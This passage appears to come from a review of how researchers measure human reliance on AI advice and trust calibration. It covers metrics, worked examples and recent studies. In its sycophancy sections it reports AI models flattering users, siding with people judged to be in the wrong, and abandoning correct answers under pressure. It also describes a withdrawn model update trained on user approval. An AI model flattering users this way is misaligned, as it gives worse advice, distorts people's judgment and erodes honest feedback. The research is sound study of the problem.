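To measure reliance, researchers give people a series of cases, show them an AI's advice and record what they decide. If the cases have known answers, the researchers can also check whether reliance is appropriate, which usually means that people follow the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Unlike trust questionnaires, these records don't depend on how people interpret the questions. But researchers must choose when to show the advice, which cases to count and what to compare the results with, and these choices can reverse a study's conclusion.

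### Deciding once or deciding twice

In a one-step protocol, people see the case and the AI's advice together and answer once. Researchers can compute how often people are right and how often their answers match the AI's, separately for right and wrong advice, but they can't tell why an answer matches. If a doctor and an AI both diagnose pneumonia, the doctor may have followed the AI or reached the same diagnosis without it.

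In a two-step protocol, people decide, see the advice and decide again, so researchers can tell which answers changed after the advice. This "judge-advisor" design comes from research on human advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a version in which participants read a profile of a person, make a yes-or-no prediction and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. They then see the AI's prediction with an explanation, make a final prediction and rate their confidence again.

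Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that researchers can't study reliance without knowing what a person decided before seeing the AI's advice. They also give an ethical reason to record this initial decision, because it matters whether the advice led someone to abandon a correct answer or the person would have been wrong anyway. They exclude cases in which the advice confirms the initial decision, because the record then doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

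The drawback is that deciding first changes how people treat the advice. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's output agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. They rarely revised their diagnoses and rated the AI less useful. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises other studies in which deciding first also reduced reliance on wrong advice, although accuracy did not differ significantly in one comparison.

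If a product shows its advice immediately, a two-step study will probably underestimate how often people follow that advice in ordinary use. Researchers can instead use the one-step protocol and add a control group that never sees the advice. Comparing the two groups gives the average effect of the advice but doesn't show which individual answers it changed.

### What researchers count

Two simple metrics measure how much people go along with an AI. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, define them as follows:

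$$\text{agreement fraction} = \frac{\text{final decisions that match the AI's}}{\text{all decisions}}$$

$$\text{switch fraction} = \frac{\text{decisions switched to match the AI's}}{\text{decisions with initial disagreement}}$$

The agreement fraction needs only one decision per case, but the switch fraction needs two. When the answer is a number, researchers can use the weight of advice (WOA), which is how far a person moves towards the advice:

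$$\text{WOA} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}|}$$

Someone who plans to give £20 to charity, hears a suggestion of £40 and gives £25 has a WOA of 5/20 = 0.25. In yes-or-no cases the WOA is always 0 or 1, and its average over the disagreements equals the switch fraction.

None of these metrics depends on whether the advice was right. Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed two more, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

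$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{switches from a wrong answer to right advice}}{\text{cases with a wrong initial answer and right advice}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right answers kept against wrong advice}}{\text{cases with a right initial answer and wrong advice}}$$

RAIR and RSR both range from 0 to 1. A person who follows all advice has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and a person who ignores all advice has the reverse.

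Over-reliance and under-reliance have no agreed formulas. The most common approach looks only at the final decision:

$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong advice followed}}{\text{all wrong advice}}, \qquad \text{under-reliance} = \frac{\text{right advice rejected}}{\text{all right advice}}$$

### Three views of the same 200 decisions

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and groups them by how they classified decisions. Ten took what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which compares the final decision with the advice. Ten took the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues, which counts only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. Two took the dominance view, in which researchers ask whether the AI's influence on a decision was beneficial or harmful. Twenty studies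 used a two-step or multi-step protocol and four used a one-step protocol, so some used both.

To see how the three views differ, suppose a doctor reads 200 X-rays and decides whether each patient has pneumonia, then sees an AI's answer and decides again. The AI is right in 160 cases. The doctor's first answer is right in 100 of those 160 and in 25 of the other 40. She keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with her. When they disagree, she switches to the AI's answer in 45 of the 60 cases where it is right and keeps her own in 10 of the 25 where it is wrong.

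| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Cases | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 100 | appropriate | not counted | beneficial reliance |
| wrong | right | right | 45 | appropriate | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | 15 | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
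| right | wrong | right | 10 | appropriate | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | 15 | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 15 | over-reliance | not counted | detrimental reliance |

Two further patterns, in which the doctor changes her mind even though the AI agreed with her, do not occur here. The terms can mislead readers, because correcting a mistake by following the AI's advice counts as "over-reliance" in the dominance view, though a beneficial kind.

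The doctor's accuracy rises from 62.5% (125 of 200 cases) to 77.5% (155 of 200). Her RAIR is 45/60 = 0.75 and her RSR is 10/25 = 0.40. Her final answer matches the AI's in 175 cases, so the agreement fraction is 87.5%. She switches to the AI's answer in 60 of the 85 disagreements, or 71%.

The doctor's over-reliance depends on the formula used. The traditional formula gives 30/40 = 75%, but in half of those 30 cases the AI only confirmed a mistake she had already made. Counting only the cases where her first answer was right gives 15/25 = 60%, which is 1 minus the RSR. In an appendix, Raees and Papangelis divide the same 15 cases by all 85 disagreements, which gives 18%. (The appendix also swaps the numerator and denominator in the weight of advice.) An over-reliance of 18% in one paper and 75% in another could therefore describe the same doctor.

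### Blind obedience scores higher

If the doctor had copied the AI's answer every time, she would have been right in 160 cases, or 80%, compared with the 77.5% she reached using her own judgment. She kept her own answer in 25 of the disagreements and was right in 10 of them and wrong in 15, so she made five fewer correct diagnoses than if she had always followed the AI.

RAIR and RSR do not reveal this on their own, because they give equal prominence to situations that are not equally common. In this example the number of correct final answers is

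$$100 + 60 \times \text{RAIR} + 25 \times \text{RSR}$$

Raising RAIR by 0.1 adds six correct diagnoses, while raising RSR by the same amount adds 2.5. A researcher who averaged the two metrics would give the doctor 0.575 and a colleague who always follows the AI 0.5, although the colleague makes fewer mistakes. With an RSR of 0.40, the doctor would need a RAIR above 0.83 to make fewer mistakes than the colleague.

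This doesn't mean doctors should always follow the AI. A doctor with the same first answers who always knew whether to keep her answer or take the AI's would be right in 185 cases (92.5%), missing only the 15 where both are wrong. A doctor who always follows the AI also provides no protection if the company replaces it with a worse one. Her accuracy would fall as far as the AI's, and an RSR of 0 would have been the warning sign of that risk. So it makes sense to report RAIR and RSR separately, next to the accuracy of the AI alone and of the person alone.

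Researchers should also report how many cases each metric is calculated from. The doctor's RSR comes from 25 X-rays, which gives it a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.23 to 0.59. The more accurate the AI is, the fewer cases a study has for calculating RSR, so RSR is least precise for the best systems.

The same problem affects metrics that combine responses to right and wrong advice into one rate of appropriate reliance. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often will increase this rate. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

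Measuring RAIR and RSR separately can expose such an effect. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw explanations based on features of the case, but a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation. The examples seem to have made the advice more persuasive whether it was right or wrong.

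### When a sensible decision counts as a mistake

All of these measures of appropriate reliance grade a decision by its outcome. Fok and Weld (2023) object in *In Search of Verifiability* that this can penalise a reasonable decision. In one example, a bank receives two identical loan applications, and the AI predicts that neither borrower is likely to default. One repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcome, following the AI was appropriate in the first case and inappropriate in the second, although nobody could have told them apart. In another example, a person who is usually right 60% of the time is unsure of an answer and defers to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the AI happens to be wrong this time, the outcome-based definition counts the decision as over-reliance.

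Luck matters less when researchers compare two groups on the same cases, because both groups face the same unlucky outcomes, but it can badly distort the absolute figures. Suppose that 10% of borrowers with a certain profile default, and that neither the AI nor anybody else can tell which ones. The best strategy is to predict that all of them will repay. If the AI predicts this and a loan officer always follows its advice, the officer will follow 100% of its wrong advice and get the worst possible score for over-reliance, even though no other strategy would have been better.

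Fok and Weld prefer a definition they call strategy-graded reliance, in which people should follow the AI when they can expect it to do better than they would. People may base that expectation only on the AI's track record, or they may also recognise the kinds of case in which it fails, as experienced photographers do when they override a camera's automatic exposure in snow, which they often do. This definition is fairer to the person but harder to apply, because researchers have to estimate how likely the AI and the person each were to be right.

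### Following too often, or following in the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this idea into a calculation. They treat the person's first answer and the AI's advice as two recommendations, and the final decision as a choice between them. The reliance level is the probability that the person chooses the AI's recommendation when the two differ:

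$$\gamma = \Pr(\text{final decision} = \text{AI's advice} \mid \text{AI's advice} \neq \text{first answer})$$

They then compare four scores, here with one point for each correct diagnosis:

- The rational baseline $R_\varnothing$ is what a person would score by always following the AI or always following their own first answer, whichever is better. For the doctor, this is 80%.
- The rational benchmark $R$ is the score of an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the two recommendations case by case. If that decision-maker can always tell who is right, the score is 92.5%.
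- The mis-reliant benchmark $R^m$ is the ideal decision-maker's score when they must follow the AI as often as the real person did, but may choose the cases.
- The behavioural score $B$ is what the person really achieved, here 77.5%.

The gap between the ideal score and the real one divides into two losses:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{R - R_\varnothing}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{R - R_\varnothing}$$

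Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, while discrimination loss comes from failing to tell in which cases the AI is better to follow.

The doctor follows the AI in 60 of 85 disagreements. The ideal decision-maker also follows it in 60, the ones where it is right. So $R^m$ equals $R$, the reliance loss is zero, and the discrimination loss is (92.5 − 77.5)/12.5 = 1.2, which exceeds 1 because the doctor did worse than the baseline. Her colleague who always follows the AI has a reliance loss of 1 and no discrimination loss, since following it every time leaves no cases to choose between.

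Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments in this way. In one, people answered questions from the US law school admission test with the help of an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suspected that explanations failed to help because people over-relied on the AI. People did follow it more often than was ideal, but this caused very little loss. Most of the loss came from following it in the wrong cases. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their judgments, so the experiment couldn't show much about how people and AI complement each other. In an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, people who decided before seeing the advice had a lower reliance loss than people who saw it immediately, but a slightly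 higher discrimination loss.

The framework is clearly better than just counting how much wrong advice people follow, but its results depend heavily on how good the ideal decision-maker is. When every case is unique, researchers can't observe how often the AI is right in cases exactly like it. Guo and colleagues then calculate an upper limit for the ideal decision-maker's score by treating the observed outcomes as if they had been knowable in advance, and a lower limit by grouping similar cases. The figure of 92.5% for the doctor is an upper limit. If the X-rays held no clue about which disagreements the AI gets wrong, the ideal decision-maker would follow it every time and score 80%. The doctor's rate of 60 in 85 would then be too low instead of exactly right.

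Even if the clues exist, the doctor may not be able to see them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats the checking of AI-assisted work as a problem of signal detection, and the same mathematics applies to advice. It separates how well people distinguish wrong advice from right (sensitivity) from how suspicious they must be before they reject it (their threshold). If $H$ is the share of wrong advice that a person rejects and $F$ is the share of right advice that they reject, sensitivity is

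$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A person who can't distinguish them at all has a $d'$ of 0, and one who rejects 84% of wrong advice and 16% of right advice has a $d'$ of about 2. In the disagreements, the doctor rejects 40% of wrong advice and 25% of right advice, so her $d'$ is −0.25 + 0.67 = 0.42. That is weak, and somebody who switched at random in 60 of the 85 disagreements would do at least as well more than one time in ten.

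With so little sensitivity, and if all mistakes are equally bad, the doctor would do best under this model to override the AI in only one or two of the 85 disagreements. She would then get about 160 cases right, the same as if she always followed the AI. On this analysis she overrides the AI far too often, even though her reliance loss is zero. The two results differ because Guo and colleagues compare her with an ideal judge, while the signal detection model finds the best policy for someone with her limited ability. A developer deciding whether to tell her that the AI is right in 71% of their disagreements needs the signal detection result, since the information would probably help her. Guo and colleagues recognise part of the problem when they say that a remedy for one kind of loss will likely affect the other.

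The harm done by each kind of mistake matters just as much. If accepting wrong advice did four times as much harm as rejecting right advice, then under the same model the doctor should reject the AI's advice in about 74 of the 85 disagreements. The appropriate rate of reliance on an AI depends on who is using it and what is at stake.

### Do people follow the advisers they trust?

Attitudes and behaviour are only loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how readily they followed its recommendations, so self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation. Even if the reliabilities of the two measures were only 0.8 and 0.7, correcting for measurement error would raise the correlation to about 0.57, leaving about two thirds of the variation unexplained.

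In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), between 38% and 44% of participants changed their decision from approval to rejection after talking to an AI, regardless of how warm or personalised its replies were. Trust in the AI's competence was only weakly related to reliance, and there was no evidence that warmth or personalisation affected reliance by changing participants' trust in the AI.

Attitude and behaviour can even conflict. In interviews and think-aloud sessions for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students expressed low trust in AI because of its made-up facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, yet they relied on it heavily. They expressed high trust in human experts but relied on them little. The study attributes this to social factors, which made the experts harder to approach than the AI.

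The best-controlled recent comparison is a November 2026 experiment by Maier, Wong and colleagues, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026). Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, discuss it with another participant, or receive no advice. They told everybody truthfully whether the adviser was an AI or a human, and promised to carry out the winner's decision. The analysis covered 572 people, including those who served as advisers.

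People rated the AI advisers as more rational, more convincing and more trustworthy than the human ones, with a large difference in trustworthiness of 0.92 standard deviations. Average donations were £25.8 after AI advice, £28.3 after human advice and £30.4 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The data were about five times as likely under the assumption that AI and human advice had equal effects as under the alternative that Maier and colleagues specified. The evidence that AI advice made no difference compared with no advice was weaker, with a ratio of 2.4. Average donations after AI advice could plausibly be up to £8 lower or £3 higher than after human advice, so the results do not rule out a modest effect.

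The experiment can't establish that trust had no influence on reliance. When advisers suggested an amount, the AI suggested £36.7 on average and the humans £35.9, so donations in the two groups would have been almost the same even if everybody had followed the advice exactly. Maier and colleagues offer these similar suggestions as one explanation for their result. The advisers also often had little to change. According to an automated analysis of the conversations, 87% of the AI advisers affirmed what the person wanted to do, compared with 47% of the human ones, and people's initial plans strongly predicted their final donations.

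A direct test of reliance would use the weight of advice to see whether people moved further towards the AI's suggestions than towards equally distant human ones. RAIR and RSR would not work here because there is no correct amount to give. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same point about personal and moral advice in general. The experiment does show that a large advantage in rated trustworthiness need not lead to different decisions, so a company would be wrong to take the ratings as evidence that its chatbot changes how much people give.

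### Can reliance stand in for trust?

Some researchers want to replace trust questionnaires with behaviour. Esposito, Desolda and Lanzilotti (2025), in *Toward a Human-Centered Metric for Evaluating Trust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, point out that people's answers to questionnaires may be biased and that it is hard to repeat user tests often enough to follow trust over time. They propose to use reliance as a proxy for trust and to measure it as

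$$T = p(d_H \mid d_{AI}) - p(d_H)$$

Here $p(d_H)$ is the probability that a person makes a certain decision without the AI, and $p(d_H \mid d_{AI})$ is the probability that they make it once they know the AI's decision. $T$ ranges from −1 to 1, and values further from zero mean greater reliance. In an example with invented data, doctors diagnose pneumonia in 4 of 10 X-rays on their own and in 9 of 10 after seeing the AI's classifications, so $T$ is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5.

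The metric can miss reliance altogether because it is calculated from totals like these, in which changes in opposite directions cancel out. In another condition of the same example, the doctors diagnose pneumonia in four X-rays before the AI's advice and four after it, and Esposito and colleagues interpret the resulting $T$ of 0 as mistrust and no reliance. But the totals would be the same if the doctors had reversed eight of their ten diagnoses on the AI's advice, four in each direction. The switch fraction doesn't have this problem, because researchers calculate it case by case.

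A deeper problem is that people also rely on things they don't trust, which a better formula would not solve. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who doesn't trust a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Similarly, if the man who lives two hours from the nearest clinic would have gone to hospital on his own judgment but stays at home because his medical chatbot tells him to, $T$ reaches its maximum whatever he thinks of the chatbot. An employee whose manager insists that she follow the software's recommendations would also appear to trust it completely. Conversely, a radiologist who greatly trusts an AI that nearly always agrees with her will hardly ever change a diagnosis, so her $T$ will be close to zero.

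Participants in laboratory experiments can keep their first answer without penalty, so they avoid the most obvious pressure to rely on an AI, but they may have little faith in that answer. Somebody who is guessing between two options has good reason to switch to an adviser who is right 55% of the time, even with very little trust in the adviser. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used two-option reasoning questions on which a separate group of students had averaged 47%. Participants answered, discussed some of the questions with an AI assistant and answered again. When they received no feedback on their answers, an assistant that had been wrong in every earlier conversation persuaded them 48% of the time and one that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time. Statistically, the two were equally persuasive. The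 high rate for the bad assistant may reflect trust, but it may also reflect how unsure people were of their own answers.

Other researchers distinguish trust from behaviour. Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, studied 71 computer science students who used GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code. They measured trust with a questionnaire and open questions rather than by the share of suggestions students accepted, because acceptance is a behaviour and trust is an attitude. Similarly, in *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), people rated how far they trusted AI-written research summaries without additional human checking, but the study does not treat high ratings as evidence that they would skip the checking.

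Esposito and colleagues plan to validate their metric by comparing it with trust questionnaires. A high correlation would be encouraging, but a low one would be hard to interpret, because either measure could be flawed or people could be relying on the AI for reasons other than trust. Varying those reasons directly would be more informative. For example, researchers could randomly offer half of the participants a free second opinion from a human expert. If this group followed the AI much less often than the others but reported the same level of trust in it, the others were relying on it partly because they had few alternatives.

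## Do users' trust and satisfaction follow the quality of the system?

Ratings are easy to collect, and developers could learn a lot from them if people reliably rated better systems higher. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020), Buçinca and colleagues warned against assuming that people do. In their experiments, people made decisions with help from an AI and rated how much they trusted and liked it, but the ratings did not predict how well they did on those same decisions. Researchers have since found systems that people rate higher even though the systems give worse advice, but also a case in which users and experts preferred the same design.

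### Right on average, wrong case by case

To find out whether trust is calibrated, researchers have to express trust and quality in the same unit. Scores on a trust questionnaire have no fixed relation to accuracy, so it is easier to ask people how likely they think it is that an answer is right. Let $p_i$ be a person's estimate for answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Two simple measures are

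$$\text{overall error} = \bar{p} - \bar{y}, \qquad \text{discrimination} = \bar{p}_{\text{right}} - \bar{p}_{\text{wrong}}$$

The overall error is the person's average estimate minus the AI's accuracy. Discrimination is their average estimate for right answers minus their average estimate for wrong ones. The Brier score is the average of $(p_i - y_i)^2$. It gets worse (higher) when the overall error moves away from zero or discrimination falls.

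Suppose a symptom chatbot gives 20 answers, of which 14 are right, and three people estimate how likely each answer is to be right.

| Person | Estimate for each right answer | Estimate for each wrong answer | Average estimate | Overall error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 85% | 35% | 70% | 0 | +50 points | 0.05 |
| Carla | 58% | 98% | 70% | 0 | −40 points | 0.41 |

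All three are perfectly calibrated overall, and in a survey they would all say the chatbot was right 70% of the time. But Ana can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones, and Carla is most confident in the wrong ones. If they follow every answer they consider more likely right than wrong, Ben follows only the 14 right answers, while Ana and Carla follow all 20, including the six wrong ones.

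In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to judge 15 AI predictions about whether a skin lesion was melanoma. For each prediction, participants saw a photo of the lesion, the AI's melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. They then rated on sliders from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. Each person saw one of five sets of cases, and the AI did better on some sets than on others.

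Trust averaged 70 and estimated accuracy 72, both close to the AI's real accuracy on the cases people saw. Ventura and colleagues warn that this apparently good calibration may be due to chance, because they compared the ratings with six different indicators of performance. The differences between the five sets of cases are another reason for doubt. Which set people saw explained about 6% of the variation in their trust ratings, but about 31% of the variation in the distance between those ratings and the AI's measured performance. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed how well the AI did on their set. The result is at least as consistent with people not noticing. If everybody gives ratings of about 70 whatever they see, the distance between their ratings and the AI's performance depends mainly on which set they got.

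The ratings also showed no sign of becoming better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is understandable because nobody told the participants which predictions were right. The analysis averages each person's ratings over all 15 cases, so it could not have distinguished Ana from Ben.

### People give flattering advice higher ratings

Poorly calibrated ratings could simply be noisy, too high for some systems and too low for others. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users rather than give accurate answers or useful criticism, is more troubling because it can raise ratings while making the advice worse.

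Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how common sycophancy is and how it affects people. They first found that, on general requests for advice, 11 leading models approved of what the user had done far more often than human advisers did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. For every post, forum users had voted that the writer was in the wrong, but the models on average sided with the writer in 51% of them.

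Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested how such answers affect the people who read them. In two, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that approved of or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Everyone then rated on seven-point scales how far they believed they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

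After the live chat, people who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to make amends. The effects were larger for the imagined conflicts, at 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% apologised or admitted fault after critical replies, compared with 50% after sycophantic ones.

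Yet people rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also reported 6% to 9% more trust and were 13% more likely to say they would come back. Scores on the integrity part of the trust scale rose too. Many participants described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore can't show whether flattery raised the ratings or criticism lowered them. In the live chats, nobody independent judged the conflicts, and some participants were presumably in the right. The imagined conflicts are better evidence that ratings diverged from quality, because the forum had agreed that the writer was at fault in those cases.

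In one of the experiments, Cheng and colleagues also tested whether distrust protects people from flattery. They told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those who were told it came from an AI trusted the source less and rated the reply lower, but the flattery changed their view of the conflict just as much.

### A more accurate assistant with lower ratings

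Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, whereas *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their standing instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. The soft and hard sycophantic versions were told to validate the user to different degrees, and the baseline had no special instructions.

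To measure accuracy under pressure, they asked each version questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, then repeatedly challenged its answers and pushed for a wrong one. The objective version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, the soft version 44.7% and the hard version 8.7%. On a general knowledge test without any pressure, all four scored between 53% and 54%. The four versions therefore had about the same general knowledge but differed in how easily pressure moved them to a wrong answer.

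Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each talk with one of the versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. On five-point scales, the objective version averaged 3.73 for trust and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.26 and 4.41 for the baseline. It also got the lowest ratings for respect. The two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the baseline on any of these measures, perhaps because the baseline was already quite sycophantic.

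Naveed and Fain's study shows that an assistant can be much more reliable than another without being rated higher. A developer who chose between these versions by user satisfaction would have rejected the most reliable one. The study doesn't show that people prefer an inaccurate assistant, because it measured accuracy and approval in different tasks. Participants who argued about the four-day week never saw the objective version defend a correct answer under pressure, so they couldn't reward it for doing so. That version's instructions may also have changed its tone, not only its willingness to disagree.

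There was also little evidence that the objective version served people better in these tasks. Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. People who talked to the objective version lost confidence in their opinion more often (14% of discussions, against 4% for the baseline), although this result was less certain after correction for multiple tests. When a question has no right answer, it is hard to say whether losing confidence is good or bad.

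In a second study, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them after feedback from one of the versions. Those with the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the baseline. But when a language model graded the final emails for quality from 0 to 5, the grades did not differ significantly. The confidence intervals rule out differences from the baseline of more than about 0.2 points. The emails were short complaints about headphones and noisy neighbours, and may have been too easy for better feedback to make much difference.

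### When approval becomes a training signal

Misleading ratings do more damage if a company uses them to train its model. Suppose that training scores each answer on its quality plus $w$ times the share of users who approve of it. A candid answer has a quality of 0.8 and an approval of 0.70, and a flattering one has a quality of 0.7 and an approval of 0.85. The flattering answer gets the higher score when

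$$0.7 + 0.85w > 0.8 + 0.70w, \quad \text{that is, when } w > 0.67$$

When the model must choose between a candid answer and a flattering one, training favours the candid answer below this weight and the flattering one above it, even though no user asked for a worse answer.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it was excessively flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, a small group of ordinary users had tried the new version and seemed to like it, while some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went with the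 users, but their approval was a poor reason to release the update, because a model trained to please users will also please them in a trial.

Models have changed since then, and Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) report more recent figures for 17 models in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*. They asked each model whether everyday choices were good or bad, and kept the topics on which it gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. Then, in a new conversation, they stated a preference for the opposite view and asked again. Depending on the model, 5% to 56% of responses reversed the original verdict, and more capable models reversed theirs less often. The eight closed models, all from OpenAI and Google, did so in at most 17.5% of responses.

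A model with a low rate on this test can still flatter people in ways that raise their ratings. Naveed and Fain tested GPT-5.4-mini, one of those eight models, without special instructions. It agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on three sets of questions where 50% would be neutral, and it validated users in 78% of its replies to personal and social questions. In their test, Jiang and colleagues counted only outright reversals of a firm verdict, and they told the models not to address the user's preference directly.

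### Cues that change trust but not accuracy

A chatbot can also gain trust through the way it talks. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test an AI health assistant, which then gave them false information, including absurd claims such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that people found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

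Liao and Sundar also gave some participants a way to check the answers. A small warning icon alone made no difference. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to verify the information, and nearly half of those who had the option did so. Because clicking was voluntary, people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to click, so the comparison may overstate the button's effect. Every answer was false, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. To find out whether checking helps people tell true answers from false ones, researchers would need to include true answers as well and see whether people still trust those.

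*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) did include both. Each of 5,151 US adults saw a screenshot of one chatbot conversation, about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The chatbot's answer was either right or wrong. The wrong answer about the drug, for example, gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Most participants also saw an indicator, such as a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or source icons.

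People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. On a five-point scale, they rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and wrong answers at 3.63. Among participants who saw a confidence indicator, answers marked as high-confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked as low-confidence 3.62. Warren and colleagues had assigned these indicators without regard to whether the answer was right. The indicators therefore changed people's ratings about as much as a real difference in accuracy did, such as that between a safe dose and a fivefold overdose, or between a correct and an incorrect calculation.

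Participants then learned whether the answer was right and rated the chatbot again. The type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to their trust. The gap in trust between chatbots that had answered correctly and those that had answered incorrectly grew from 0.08 to 1.9 standard deviations. Among participants who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by about 0.5 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.4 if it was wrong.

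Once people knew whether the answer was correct, they cared much more about that than about labels, which is encouraging. But the second question reminded them whether the answer had been right, so it almost suggested what to say. People also changed their opinion of the whole chatbot after a single answer, which is weak evidence about its accuracy. Outside an experiment, users rarely see the correct answer afterwards.

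The experiment does not show that confidence indicators are useless. If high-confidence answers were right more often, people who paid attention to the label and understood it would be better at telling good answers from bad ones. But in interviews for the same project, some people took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that came from the cited source. One participant assumed that a very confident AI had already checked its answer, so she didn't need to.

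### Developers who thought they were faster

Even experts can misjudge how much a system helps them with their own work. In 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, studied 16 experienced open-source developers working on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools. *IACDM* (2026), which proposes a method for AI-assisted programming, reports that the developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

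The slowdown is not certain. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reproduced METR's estimate of 18.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6% to 39.0%. A method that is more cautious with so few developers gave an interval from −0.2% to 41.6%, which just includes zero. But the developers believed they had saved 20%, which is far outside both intervals, so they overestimated their gain even if AI had no effect on their speed.

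A likely reason is that each developer did each task only once. They knew roughly how long a task had taken with AI, but they had to imagine how long it would have taken without it. Being a skilled programmer doesn't necessarily make someone good at estimating that.

The tools in that trial date from early 2025, so its result is weak evidence of how AI affects programmers now. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and newer tools. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the new recruits, tasks took 4% less time with AI (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

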